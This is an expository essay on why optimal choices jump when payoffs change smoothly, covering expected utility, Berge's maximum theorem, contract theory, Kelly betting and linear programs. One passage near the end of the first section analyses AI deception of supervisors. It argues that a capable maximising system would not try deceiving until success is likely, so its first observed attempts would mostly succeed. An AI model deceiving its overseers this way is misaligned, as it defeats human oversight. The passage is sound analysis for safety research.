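# Why optimal choices jump when payoffs change smoothly

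## What jumps, and what does not, when the best choice changes?

Expected utility theory holds that, when outcomes are uncertain, an agent should average each option's possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities, and choose the option with the highest average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* presents it as the orthodox theory of how a rational agent should choose, and economists, engineers and AI researchers use it heavily.

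An agent that always chooses the best option keeps making the same choice over long stretches of gradual change. When two options become equally good, a tiny further change makes it switch entirely from one to the other. The agent gains almost nothing by switching, but other people may gain or lose a great deal.

### A courier with two roads

Suppose a courier can deliver a parcel by either of two roads. The safe road never fails and is worth 6 to the courier. The shortcut is worth 6.5 if it succeeds, because the parcel arrives early, and 1 if it fails, because the courier gets stuck and the customer sends the parcel back. Let q be the probability that the shortcut succeeds. This probability is also the courier's ability, and it rises gradually with practice.

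The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act A as

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P_A(o) is the probability of an outcome given the act, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome, a number for how much the agent prefers it. The safe road has one outcome, so its expected utility is 6. The shortcut has two, and its expected utility is 6.5q + 1(1 − q), which simplifies to 1 + 5.5q.

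The payoff gap is the expected payoff of one option minus that of its rival. The gap between the shortcut and the safe road is 5.5q − 5, which is negative when q is low and reaches zero at q = 5/5.5 = 10/11, or about 0.909. That success rate is the indifference point, where both roads are equally good. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. The courier faces only one situation, so the best policy is "always the safe road" when q is below 10/11 and "always the shortcut" when q is above it. The value of the problem is the expected payoff of the best available option, here the larger of 6 and 1 + 5.5q.

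| Success rate q | Shortcut's expected utility | Payoff gap | Best choice | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 5.675 | −0.325 | safe road | 6 |
| 0.90 | 5.95 | −0.05 | safe road | 6 |
| 0.92 | 6.06 | +0.06 | shortcut | 6.06 |
| 1 | 6.5 | +0.5 | shortcut | 6.5 |

The route stays the same when the courier improves from 0.85 to 0.90, but changes for every trip with the smaller improvement from 0.90 to 0.92. That second improvement raises the value only from 6 to 6.06. Plotted against q, the value is flat up to 10/11 and then rises with a slope of 5.5. The two pieces meet, so the curve has a kink (its slope changes suddenly) but no break. This is an instance of a general result, and Milgrom and Segal (2002), in *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets*, worked out how the slope of the value behaves for choice sets of any kind.

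The best choice can also change when the success rate q does not. If q stays at 0.90, the shortcut is worth 5.95. A new toll that lowers the safe road's value from 6 to 5.94 then makes the courier switch to the shortcut, although no road has become easier to travel.

The point at which the best choice switches depends on the sizes of the payoffs, not just their ranking. In the encyclopedia's example, a walker must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Carrying it is worth 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains. Carrying it has the higher expected payoff, 5 against 4. If the three payoffs are instead 4, 8 and 2, their order is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home is now better, 4.4 against 4. The walker's indifference point has moved from a 50% chance of rain to about 67%. Similarly, someone who knows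 only that the courier prefers an early parcel to a punctual one, and a punctual one to a returned one, cannot tell whether the switch will come at 0.6 or at 0.99.

Doctors can use a similar calculation, called the threshold model, to decide whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. *The threshold model revisited* sets out the classic form, by Pauker and Kassirer, in which the expected utilities of treating and not treating are both straight lines in the probability of disease. The doctor should treat if the probability is above the point where the lines cross. *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) gives this threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treatment to a patient who has the disease and H is the harm to one who does not. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the doctor should treat at any probability above 10%. The same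 formula applies to the courier. Compared with the safe road, a successful shortcut gains 0.5 and a failed one loses 5, so B/H is 0.1 and the threshold is 1/1.1, which is 10/11 again. The courier should take the shortcut only when success is very likely, because failure loses much more than success gains.

### Who bears the jump

The courier's action jumps at the indifference point, and so does the share of deliveries that fail. That share is zero while the courier keeps to the safe road, and it jumps to 1/11, about 9%, when the courier starts using the shortcut. It then falls back to zero as q rises to 1. So customers get the worst service when the courier has just become good enough to try the shortcut. A courier with a success rate of 0.90 stays on the safe road and loses no parcels, while a more able one with a rate of 0.92 takes the shortcut and loses eight in a hundred.

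The third quantity is the loss to someone outside the bargain. Suppose the shortcut crosses a garden, and each trip destroys plants worth 3 to the owner. The owner's loss jumps from 0 to 3 per trip as q rises past 10/11, and unlike the failure rate, it does not fall with further practice. At q = 0.92, the courier gains 0.06 by switching and the owner loses 50 times as much. At q = 0.91, the courier gains 0.005 and the owner loses 600 times as much. The ratio has no upper limit, because the courier's gain shrinks to zero as q approaches 10/11 from above while the owner's loss stays at 3.

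The closest formal parallel is in contract theory, which studies how a principal should pay an agent for work that the principal cannot observe. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, use an example in which the agent can do nothing, make an effort that costs 1, or make a bigger effort that costs 2. The principal's expected rewards from these are 0, 4 and 6. Suppose the principal pays the agent a fixed share of the reward, and we raise that share slowly from zero. Until the share reaches a quarter, the agent does best by doing nothing. At a quarter, the pay for the smaller effort just covers its cost, so the agent's payoff is zero either way, but the principal's payoff jumps from 0 to 3 when the agent starts to work. At a share of one half, the agent is indifferent between the two levels of effort, each of which leaves the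 agent with 1, but the principal's payoff jumps from 2 to 3 when the agent switches to the bigger effort.

As the share rises, the agent's payoff changes continuously, with a bend at each point where the agent switches action. The principal's payoff falls as she gives more away, but jumps up at each switch. *Deep Contract Design via Discontinuous Networks* (2023) proves that the principal's payoff can be discontinuous exactly where the agent is indifferent between two actions, which is one reason the neural networks it proposes for finding good contracts are also discontinuous. In *Combinatorial Contracts Beyond Gross Substitutes* (2023), the agent can take any combination of the available actions, and the number of switching points, or critical values, can grow exponentially with the number of actions.

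The principal gets the whole jump because, as Dütting and colleagues note, the two payoffs always add up to the total that the chosen action creates. An indifferent agent gets the same payoff before and after the switch, so any change in the total must fall on the principal. With the courier and the garden owner, the total drops from 6 to 3 at the indifference point, and the owner loses all 3. A principal who pays by share is fairly safe from such losses, since a larger share moves the agent toward actions with higher rewards for her, and the jumps raise her payoff. The courier's interests have no such link to the garden, so a jump can hurt the owner.

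At a success rate of exactly 10/11, the best-choice set, which contains every option that reaches the value, includes both roads, so the courier may take either. Contract theorists usually assume that an indifferent agent does what the principal would like, because a tiny extra payment would make the agent strictly prefer it. This convention settles the choice only at 10/11 and does not remove the jump between 0.90 and 0.92.

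The courier's selfishness is partly to blame for the jump in the owner's loss. But expected utility theory does not require selfish preferences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and a courier may care about the garden. One who counted the owner's loss in full would value the shortcut at 3.5 at most and would never use it. Any weight above one sixth is enough to rule out the shortcut, because a sixth of 3 is 0.5, the most the shortcut can gain over the safe road. A courier who cares less than that still switches. With a weight of one tenth, the indifference point moves up to about 0.964, so the switch comes later, but the owner's loss still jumps by the full 3.

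### Best choice, behaviour and ability

So far the courier has been a perfect maximiser. With a real agent, it is easy to confuse three separate claims. The first is that the best choice jumps, which is a claim about payoffs and can be proved mathematically. The second is that the agent's behaviour jumps, which depends on how the agent makes decisions. The third is that the agent's ability, q, jumps, for example from 0.5 to 0.95 on the day the courier finds a map.

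People's behaviour need not jump when the best choice does. Djulbegovic and colleagues tested the threshold model in a survey of 41 participants, all but two of them practising physicians, using six written cases. Three concerned a possible blood clot in the lung and three a form of leukaemia. In the clot cases the probability of disease stayed at 50% while the benefits and harms of treatment varied, which moved the threshold. The instructions for the first case stated the rule, which was to treat if the probability exceeded a given figure. Fewer physicians chose to treat when the threshold was higher, as the model predicts. Yet the expected utility threshold matched individual answers less well than a model that combines calculation with intuition and anticipated regret. The decisions were hypothetical, and a change in the share of a group choosing treatment is weak evidence about how any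 one member decides. The totals could look much the same whether each physician switched abruptly at a personal threshold or wavered over a wide range. Some agents do change gradually, for instance by taking the shortcut on a few trips at first and on more later.

Researchers disagree about whether ability jumps in language models, the AI systems that produce text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes "emergent abilities", which are absent in small models and seem to appear suddenly once a model passes a certain size. It also describes the reply by Schaeffer and colleagues that the suddenness may come from how ability is measured. A test that gives credit only for a completely correct answer can show a sharp rise while the probability the model gives to each correct piece of text climbs smoothly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026)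 followed models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, through ten training runs each, with different random starting points. Certain abilities arrived sharply, at unpredictable moments in training, when a model learned the patterns of attention (which earlier words to draw on) that a task needs. These models are small, but the result makes it hard to argue that sudden gains always come from the measurement. Progress could still be smooth overall, since the chance that a run succeeds rises with model size.

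*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) leaves the dispute open and notes that capability keeps improving on either view. The best-known measure of that improvement comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and scores tasks by how long they take a human. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's original data the length of task leading models could complete doubled every four months, and that some abilities are still growing exponentially. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the update for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Growth like this is fast but steady, with each generation of models not far ahead of the last.

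Smooth progress does not by itself guarantee that weak attempts at deception will appear before strong ones. *Continuity Assumptions* argues that if progress is continuous, AI systems should pass through a stage at which they try to deceive people and do it badly, and that researchers could learn from these attempts what works against them. The courier example shows that this argument needs another premise. If the courier's shortcut stands for deceiving a supervisor, and success for not getting caught, a maximiser with a success rate of 0.85 is already good at deception but does not try it, because the attempt is not worthwhile at that rate. Observers who watch only its behaviour see no attempts at 0.85 or 0.90, and the first ones they see, at 0.92, succeed about eleven times out of twelve. Weak attempts will show up early only if something makes the agent try before trying is worthwhile,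 or if the odds vary enough between occasions that some easy cases cross the threshold before the rest.

The record can also hide a sudden change in ability. If the courier's success rate rose overnight from 0.5 to 0.9, the route would stay the same and nobody watching the road would notice. In either case, someone who knew the payoffs and tested the courier directly on the shortcut could work out how close the switch was. The open question is when a jump in the best choice produces a jump in an agent's behavior, even though its ability has grown smoothly.

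## Why does the value stay continuous when the choice does not?

When the courier's success rate passes 10/11, the route changes completely, but the value keeps rising from 6 without a jump. The reason is the maximum theorem, which the French mathematician Claude Berge published in 1959. As Kraemer explains in *Berge's maximum theorem is overpowered (and weak)*, this continuity matters to someone who maximises a payoff under limits estimated from an experiment, because it means a small error in those limits cannot make the calculated maximum badly wrong.

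Let t stand for whatever is changing, such as the courier's success rate. Write C(t) for the set of options available at t, and f(t, a) for the payoff of option a. The value is then

V(t) = max f(t, a) over all a in C(t),

and the best-choice set contains every a that reaches V(t). The theorem, as Torres (2014), in *The Theorem of the Maximum*, states it, has two assumptions. The payoff f must be continuous, so that a small change in t or in a changes the payoff only a little. And C(t) must be non-empty and compact, and must vary continuously with t. A set of numbers is compact if it is bounded and includes its end points, which ensures that a best option exists. (Nobody can pick the largest number below 1.) A set varies continuously if options neither appear nor vanish out of nowhere, so that every option available at t has a close substitute just before and just after, and the other way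 round. Under these assumptions V is continuous, and the best-choice set is non-empty, compact and "upper hemicontinuous", which is weaker than continuous.

### Only a tie can change the choice

The proof is short when the same finite set of options is available at every t, since the second assumption then holds automatically. Let ε be the largest change in any single payoff between t and a nearby point t′. Because the payoffs are continuous and finite in number, ε approaches 0 as t′ approaches t.

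Between t and t′, the value V changes by at most ε, the largest change in any option's payoff. The option that is best at t still has a payoff of at least V(t) − ε at t′, so V(t′) is at least V(t) − ε. The same argument with t and t′ swapped shows that V(t) is at least V(t′) − ε.

Suppose one option's payoff at t exceeds every other option's by at least m. If no payoff changes by more than ε between t and t′, that option still leads by at least m − 2ε at t′. This lead is positive whenever ε is below m/2, so a strictly best option remains best nearby, and the choice can change only where the lead is zero. At a success rate of q = 0.85, the safe road leads by 0.325. The shortcut's payoff rises by 5.5 for each unit of q, so the safe road keeps its lead until q has risen by 0.325/5.5, or about 0.059, to 10/11.

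Nothing in this argument protects a quantity that the agent is not maximising, such as the garden owner's loss.

### Which option can become best next

Upper hemicontinuity limits how the best-choice set can change. When t moves slightly away from a given point, every option that is then best must lie close to one that was best at that point. The set can still shrink suddenly. At q = 10/11 the courier's best-choice set contains both roads, but on either side it contains only one. Full continuity also requires lower hemicontinuity, which means that no member can drop out suddenly, and this condition fails at a tie.

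Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, applies the theorem to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take, and traces unstable policies to this sudden shrinking. Xu proves that an agent cannot soften the jump by dividing its choices evenly among tied actions. With m tied actions, each has probability 1/m, and the slightest extra reward for one of them raises that action's probability to 1. A courier who split trips evenly between two tied routes would go from taking the shortcut on half the trips to taking it on all of them.

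The proof also limits which options can become best after a small change. If no payoff moves by more than ε, the new best option must already have been within 2ε of the old one. Suppose a courier with a success rate of 0.90 can also take a ferry. The usual route is worth 6, the shortcut 5.95 and the ferry 4. If a change in tolls or fuel prices moves each payoff by at most 0.1, the shortcut could become best, since it is only 0.05 behind, but the ferry could not. A record of past trips would not show which options are close to the best, because the courier has used neither the shortcut nor the ferry.

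When rewards add up over many steps, the list of candidates grows. Xu shows that the value of an action can change by up to 1/(1 − γ) times the largest change in any reward, where each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before. For γ = 0.99, the value can change by up to 100 times the largest reward change.

### When the best choice moves smoothly

A choice can also change gradually if the options form a continuous range. Suppose an agent picks any number a from −1 to 1 while t rises from below zero to above zero. Whether the choice changes gradually or jumps depends on the shape of the payoff.

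| Payoff | Best a when t is negative | Best a at t = 0 | Best a when t is positive | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ta − a²/2 | t | 0 | t | t²/2 |
| ta | −1 | every a from −1 to 1 | 1 | absolute value of t |
| ta − (a² − 1)² | −1 | −1 and 1 | 1 | absolute value of t |

(For the payoff ta − a²/2, the table holds while t itself stays between −1 and 1.)

If the payoff is ta − a²/2, its slope in a is t − a, which is zero at a = t. The best choice therefore equals t, and the value has no kink.

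The payoff ta is linear in a, so it is highest at the right end of the interval when t is positive and at the left end when t is negative. As t goes from −0.01 to 0.01, the best choice jumps from −1 to 1, but the value is 0.01 in both cases. The lecture notes *Correspondences and Hemicontinuity* (2024) show the same behavior for a linear payoff over a square. The best point jumps from one corner to another, and at the moment of the switch every point on the edge between them is equally good.

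The payoff ta − (a² − 1)² has two humps. The subtracted term is zero at both ends and 1 in the middle, so at t = 0 the ends pay 0 and the middle pays −1. For positive t, the most any choice can pay is t, and only a = 1 pays that much. The value and the jump are the same as for ta, but an agent that starts at −1 and makes only small improvements behaves differently under the two payoffs. With ta, it starts moving right as soon as t is positive. With the two-humped payoff, it stays near the left hump until t reaches about 1.54, when that hump disappears and its behaviour jumps, long after the best choice did.

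The payoff ta − a²/2 differs in being strictly concave, which means that an option halfway between any two others pays more than the average of the two. If two options were tied for best, the option halfway between them would pay more than either, and it would be available because the choice is divisible. That is impossible, so there is only one best option at each t. Since the set of best options always has one member and cannot jump to a distant one, the best choice moves continuously with t.

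Making a choice divisible does not by itself stop it from jumping. Suppose the courier can send a share s of the parcels by the shortcut and the rest by the safe road. The average payoff per parcel is then 6 + s(5.5q − 5), a straight line in s, so the best share still jumps from 0 to 1 at q = 10/11. If congestion on the shortcut lowers the average payoff by s²/2, the best share above q = 10/11 equals the payoff gap, 5.5q − 5, which is 6% of parcels at q = 0.92 and half of them at q = 1. The garden owner's loss also rises gradually.

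Greater ability may also widen the range of options instead of changing their payoffs. In an example from Torres, the payoff of a is fixed at a³ − a², and the agent can choose any a between −x and x, where x grows. Every a between 0 and 1 has a negative payoff, so the best choice stays at 0 until x reaches 1. Although the range widens smoothly, the best choice then jumps to 1, after which it rises with x. Torres attributes the jump to the payoff not being concave.

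### How far does risk aversion help?

A risk-averse person gets less utility from each extra pound than from the one before, so their utility is strictly concave in money. Whether this removes the jump depends on what the person is choosing. For example, a gambler can stake any share b of their money at even odds on an event with probability p. If they maximise expected money, they end up on average with 1 + b(2p − 1) times the original sum. This is linear in b, so the best stake is nothing if p is below one half and everything if p is above it.

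Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, studied a gambler who wants money to grow at the fastest exponential rate, which amounts to maximising the expected logarithm of wealth,

p log(1 + b) + (1 − p) log(1 − b).

Setting the slope in b to zero gives a best stake of b = 2p − 1 when p is above one half. Otherwise the best stake is zero. As p rises from 0.49 to 0.51, a gambler who maximises expected money goes from staking nothing to staking everything, while Kelly's gambler goes from staking nothing to staking 2% of his money.

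Suppose instead that the bookmaker accepts only one stake, half of the gambler's money. Someone who maximises expected money takes this bet when p is above 0.5, and Kelly's gambler when p is above about 0.63. Both still jump from staking nothing to staking half at their threshold. Risk aversion makes the stake change gradually when the gambler can choose any amount, but it only moves the threshold when the choice is yes or no.

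A yes-or-no choice can make a continuous choice jump too. *The endogenous grid method for discrete-continuous dynamic choice models* (Iskhakov, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2017) solves a model of a worker who decides in each period how much to spend and whether to retire for good. The utility of spending is logarithmic, so it is strictly concave. If the worker cannot retire, the best amount to spend is a linear function of wealth. Once retirement is an option, the best amount jumps at several levels of wealth.

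### Ties are rare, but gradual change finds them

If jumps happen only at exact ties, they may be too rare to matter. Two payoffs that vary independently over a continuous range have zero probability of being equal in a single random draw. Cox (2018) proves a much more general result in *Almost Sure Uniqueness of a Global Minimum Without Convexity*, covering random functions that may have many dips and a continuous range of options. Under weak conditions, the probability that two or more points share the lowest value is zero, and the same holds for the highest value. The main condition is, roughly, that the randomness can break a tie between any two options.

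That condition fails when options are copies of one another. One of Cox's applications is fitting data with a mixture of several bell curves. Swapping the labels on the curves doesn't change the fit, so there is usually more than one best fit. Coarse scoring also produces ties. Xu argues that ties are common when language models learn to reason, because many valid chains of reasoning lead to the same correct answer, and a reward based only on the answer scores them all equally.

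A payoff that changes continuously will often pass through a tie, even where a random draw would rarely produce one. If q is drawn at random between 0 and 1, the chance of hitting exactly 10/11 is zero. But if a courier's q rises gradually from 0.85 to 0.95, it must pass through 10/11, because the payoff gap goes continuously from −0.325 to +0.225 and must be zero somewhere in between. A three-way tie would require two separate gaps to reach zero at the same moment, so most switches along a path are between just two options.

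*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives the example of a runner on a treadmill. Speeding the treadmill up a little changes the best policy abruptly if the runner is only barely faster than the treadmill, but has no effect on it if the runner is much faster.

### When the value itself jumps

Suppose the courier may use the shortcut only with a permit, which the town grants at a success rate of 0.95. The shortcut is worth 6.225 at that rate, so the value jumps from 6 to 6.225 on the day the permit arrives. The payoffs are still continuous, but the set of options is not, and the theorem no longer applies. (A permit granted at 0.85 would have left the value at 6, because the shortcut was worth only 5.675 then.)

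Delatte (2022), in *Lecture 10. Berge's maximum theorem*, proves in two steps that the value is continuous, with each step using a different part of the assumption about options. The value cannot suddenly fall as t moves away from a given point because no option can suddenly vanish, and it cannot suddenly rise because none can suddenly appear.

A constraint can take options away in a less obvious way. *Optimal Switching in Finite Horizon under State Constraints* (2014) gives an example in which a controller must keep a quantity from falling below zero until a fixed end date, and each change of operating mode reduces the payoff. The controller never has to switch if the quantity is just large enough to last, but must switch if it is even slightly smaller, so the value jumps down at that threshold.

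When a cost jumps as the situation changes, both the value and the best policy generally jump too, according to *Nonsmooth optimal value and policy functions in mechanical systems* (2017). But the value can stay continuous even when the payoff jumps. *Envelope theorem and discontinuous optimisation* (2021) describes someone who starts at a point x on a line from 0 to 2 and can move at a cost. The payoff is 0 at points below 1 and y at any point y from 1 upwards, so it jumps from 0 to 1 at the point 1. Suppose moving costs 2 per unit of distance. Anyone who starts below 0.5 does best to stay, anyone between 0.5 and 1 does best to move to 1, and anyone beyond 1 does best to stay. The value is 0 up to x = 0.5, 2x − 1 from there to x = 1, and x after that, so it is continuous. The choice still jumps at x = 0.5, from staying there to moving to 1.

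Berge's assumptions are therefore sufficient for a continuous value but not necessary. Kraemer objects that they also make the worst attainable payoff continuous, which hardly anyone needs. A firm that could lose unlimited amounts of money violates them, even if its best profit changes smoothly. Feinberg, Kasyanov and Kraemer (2021) set out weaker conditions in *Continuity of Parametric Optima for Possibly Discontinuous Functions and Noncompact Decision Sets*. One of them, taken from Tian and Zhou, is necessary and sufficient to prevent sudden falls in the value. It requires that any payoff attainable now remain very nearly attainable after a small change, though possibly through a different option. The person on the line meets this condition, since someone just short of 1 can reach it with almost no loss of payoff.

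### Kink or jump?

Given these results, a kink in the plot of the value against t suggests that the optimal choice switches at a tie there, while a jump suggests some other cause.

The envelope theorem of Milgrom and Segal explains the kink. Wherever the value has a well-defined slope, that slope equals the slope of the best option's payoff, with the option held fixed. An option that overtakes another must be gaining on it, so the slope of the value normally rises at the switch. For the courier, the slope rises from 0 to 5.5. In the retirement model of Iskhakov and colleagues, the value of wealth has a kink where the worker is indifferent between working and retiring, and the value is steeper on the retirement side. *Optimal Timing of Decisions* (2017) notes that a job seeker's value usually has a kink at the reservation wage, the lowest wage worth accepting.

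Economists already use this link when they compute optimal plans. *A Fast Upper Envelope Scan Method for Discrete-Continuous Dynamic Programming*, by Dobrescu and Shanker, proposes an algorithm that has to discard many false solutions. It does this by letting the policy jump only where the value is not concave, which is where a kink of this kind would be.

It matters whether the slope rises or falls at a kink. Clausen and Strub (2013), in *A General and Intuitive Envelope Theorem*, contrast the rising slope at an indifference point with the falling slope of take-home pay at an income where the tax rate steps up, where no choice has switched. The value for the person on the line has a kink of each kind. Its slope rises from 0 to 2 at x = 0.5, where the chosen position jumps, and falls from 2 to 1 at x = 1, where the position does not jump.

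The test can miss a switch. If one option pays 0 and another pays t³, the best choice switches at t = 0, but the two payoffs have the same slope there, so the value has no kink. The test can also suggest a switch where there is none, because a rising slope may come from a single option whose own payoff bends, for example if the courier's employer starts paying a bonus above a certain success rate.

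A jump in value rules out an ordinary switch between continuous payoffs, but it does not identify the cause. A courier whose success rate jumps from 0.5 to 0.95 on finding a map gains 0.225 at once, exactly as much as the courier whose permit arrives at 0.95. The test also works only on the payoff that the agent is maximising. Anyone who applies it to measured scores first has to check that they measure that payoff, because a score that tracks something else, such as the damage to the garden, can jump at an ordinary tie.

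## Why do linear problems have their answers at corners?

A payoff that is linear in one quantity is highest at an end of the range. Something similar happens when a person chooses many quantities at once. In a linear program, the chooser picks quantities x₁, …, xₙ to maximise

c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ

under constraints that are also linear, each of the form

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b.

Each c is what one unit of an activity earns, each b is how much of a resource is available, and each a is how much of that resource one unit of the activity uses. The feasible set is the set of all plans that meet every constraint. A corner is a feasible plan that does not lie between two other feasible plans.

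### A farm with two crops

Suppose a farmer has 10 hectares of land and 24 units of labour. A hectare of wheat uses 1 unit of labour and earns 1. A hectare of vegetables uses 3 units and earns v. The feasible plans, written as (hectares of wheat, hectares of vegetables), form a four-sided figure with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0), (3, 7) and (0, 8). The plan (3, 7) uses all the land and labour, while (0, 8) uses all the labour but leaves 2 hectares idle.

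| Earnings per hectare of vegetables (v) | Best plan | Labour used | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | (10, 0) | 10 | 10 |
| 1.1 | (3, 7) | 24 | 10.7 |
| 2.9 | (3, 7) | 24 | 23.3 |
| 3.1 | (0, 8) | 24 | 24.8 |

The best plan is (10, 0) when v is below 1, (3, 7) when v is between 1 and 3, and (0, 8) when v is above 3. Its value is 10 in the first range, 3 + 7v in the second, and 8v in the third. These pieces meet at v = 1 and v = 3, so the value is continuous, with kinks at those two points. The slope of the value is the area planted with vegetables, which jumps from 0 to 7 at the first kink and from 7 to 8 at the second.

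If v rises from 0.99 to 1.01, the farmer gains 0.07 by switching, but a mill that buys the farm's wheat loses seven tenths of its supply, and the farm's demand for labour more than doubles.

### Why some corner is always best

Every plan in a bounded feasible set is a weighted average of corners. For example, the plan (5.5, 3.5) is 40% of (10, 0), 50% of (3, 7) and 10% of (0, 0). Because earnings are linear, a plan's earnings are the same weighted average of the corners' earnings. At v = 2 the three corners earn 10, 17 and 0, so the plan earns 4 + 8.5 + 0 = 12.5. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so no plan can earn more than the best corner.

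An unbounded feasible set may have no best plan, because earnings could grow without limit, or it may have a best plan but no corners. Suppose a trader can hold any amounts of two goods, including negative amounts, as long as they add up to at most 10. If each unit earns 1, every pair that adds up to exactly 10 is best, but none is a corner. *Week 2 Lecture Notes*, from an MIT course, states that every linear objective with a finite optimum has an optimal corner if and only if the feasible set contains no line that runs forever in both directions. The trader's set contains such lines, but a farm's cannot, because nobody can plant a negative number of hectares.

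A plan that is not a corner can tie for best. At v = 1, every plan on the edge between (10, 0) and (3, 7) earns 10. Some methods move from corner to corner and return one end of this edge. Interior-point methods approach the answer from inside the feasible set and return a plan partway along the edge. If v is slightly above or below 1, both kinds of method return the same plan.

### A cone for each corner

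A corner is best if no move along an edge away from it would raise earnings. Suppose wheat earns w per hectare instead of 1. From (3, 7), the farmer can replace a hectare of vegetables with a hectare of wheat, which changes earnings by w − v. Or the farmer can give up 3 hectares of wheat, which frees enough labour for 1 more hectare of vegetables and changes earnings by v − 3w. Neither move raises earnings if v is between w and 3w, so (3, 7) is best for exactly those values of w and v.

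If we plot w and v on two axes, these pairs form a wedge with its point at the origin. Mathematicians call it a cone because multiplying both earnings by the same positive number keeps a pair inside it. The corner (10, 0) is best in another cone, where w is positive or zero and v is at most w. The corner (0, 8) is best where v is positive or zero and at least 3w, and (0, 0) is best where neither crop makes a profit. Together the four cones fill the plane. Klee and Kleinschmidt (1990) set out the general result for any number of activities in *Geometry of the Gass-Saaty Parametric Cost LP Algorithm*. Each corner is best for a cone of objectives, and two cones can meet only along their boundaries. If the feasible set is bounded, the cones cover every possible objective.

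As v rises with w fixed at 1, the objective moves up a vertical line. The best plan stays the same while the objective is inside one cone, and jumps to a different corner when the objective crosses into the next.

In two dimensions, a sharper corner stays best over a wider range of objective directions, because the angle at a corner and the angle of its cone add up to 180 degrees. The corner at (10, 0) has an angle of 45 degrees and a cone of 135, while the corner at (3, 7) has an angle of about 153 degrees and a cone of only about 27. If a feasible set has many blunt corners joined by short edges, the best plan changes often as the objective turns, but only a little each time. In the limiting case of a disc, the best plan moves smoothly around the rim.

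### Finding every switch in advance

Parametric programming studies how the answer to such a problem changes as its numbers vary. Holder (2010), in *Parametric LP Analysis*, traces it to work by Gass, Saaty and Mills in the mid-1950s. Saaty and Gass (1954), in *Parametric Objective Function (Part 1)*, let the objective depend on a single number and gave a procedure for finding the best plan at every value of that number. Except in some degenerate cases, each best plan stays best over one interval of values, and neighbouring intervals share just one point. Each plan has only one interval because a straight line that leaves one of the cones cannot enter it again.

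On the farm, the procedure starts at v = 0 with the plan (10, 0). Replacing a hectare of wheat with vegetables changes earnings by v − 1, so this plan stays best until v reaches 1. The procedure then follows the edge to (3, 7), where labour runs out. From there, adding a hectare of vegetables means giving up three of wheat, which changes earnings by v − 3, so the best plan switches to (0, 8) at v = 3. No further move becomes profitable as v rises, so the procedure finds every switch in two steps without testing one value of v after another.

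A larger problem can have far more switches. Klee and Kleinschmidt report that, in Murty's worst cases, the number of steps grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Borgwardt and Haimovich found that it grows at most polynomially for the average problem, under reasonable assumptions about the data. Gass and Saaty's *Parametric Objective Function (Part 2)* (1955) outlined an extension to several numbers changing at once.

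The same method helps people who have two goals and are unsure how to weigh them. Gass and Saaty's *The computational algorithm for the parametric objective function* (1955) shows how to find all the solutions as the relative weight on the two goals changes. Holder mentions a later use in designing a regional network for allocating livers, where the goals were efficiency and equity.

But changing the weight may never produce the compromise someone wants. Suppose a government wants the farmer to grow 5 hectares of each crop, which is feasible, and subsidises vegetables. No subsidy makes (5, 5) the only best plan. As the subsidy rises, the farmer switches from no vegetables to 7 hectares, and (5, 5) is one of many plans that tie at the switching point. A quota works better, because forbidding more than 5 hectares of vegetables makes (5, 5) a corner, and it is the best plan whenever v is above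 1. The government can then change the vegetable area gradually by changing the quota.

### Earnings, resources and skill

A quota changes a constraint, and so does a change in the amount of labour. Let v stay at 2 while the farmer's labour L varies. When L is between 10 and 30, the best plan is

((30 − L)/2, (L − 10)/2),

which gives (3, 7) at L = 24. Each extra unit of labour moves half a hectare from wheat to vegetables, and nothing jumps. The same corner remains best throughout, but the corner itself slides, from (10, 0) at L = 10 to (0, 10) at L = 30.

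Mangasarian and Shiau (1985), in *Lipschitz Continuity of Solutions of Linear Inequalities, Programs and Complementarity Problems*, proved that this holds in general. When resources change, every plan that was best before has a new best plan within K times the size of the change. K depends on how much of each resource the activities use, but not on what they earn. *Asymptotic confidence sets for random linear programs* (2023) attributes a bound of this kind, on how far the whole set of best plans moves, to Walkup and Wets (1969). These results guarantee only that a nearby best plan exists, so a farmer who is indifferent between several plans could still jump from one to another for no reason.

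Mangasarian and Shiau also showed that no such bound holds for changes in earnings, using an example with two activities. The chooser maximises (1 + δ)x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ cannot be negative and add up to at most 1. The best plan is (0, 1) when δ is slightly below zero and (1, 0) when it is slightly above. The plan moves the same distance however small the change in δ across zero, so no constant K is large enough.

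A change in earnings rotates the lines of equal total earnings relative to the edges of the feasible set, and the answer jumps from one corner to another when those lines become parallel to an edge. A change in resources slides the edges without rotating them, so it does not cause this kind of jump.

Greater skill can also change how much of a resource each activity uses, which rotates an edge. Suppose the farmer learns to grow vegetables with less labour, so that a hectare needs k units instead of 3. At v = 2, the area of vegetables is 14/(k − 1), which rises smoothly from 7 to 10 hectares as k falls from 3 to 2.4. At v = 2.8, the area rises smoothly to about 7.8 hectares as k falls to 2.8, then jumps to about 8.6 as the last 2.2 hectares of wheat disappear. Giving up k hectares of wheat frees enough labour to grow one hectare of vegetables, and once k falls below 2.8, the vegetables are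 worth more than the wheat.

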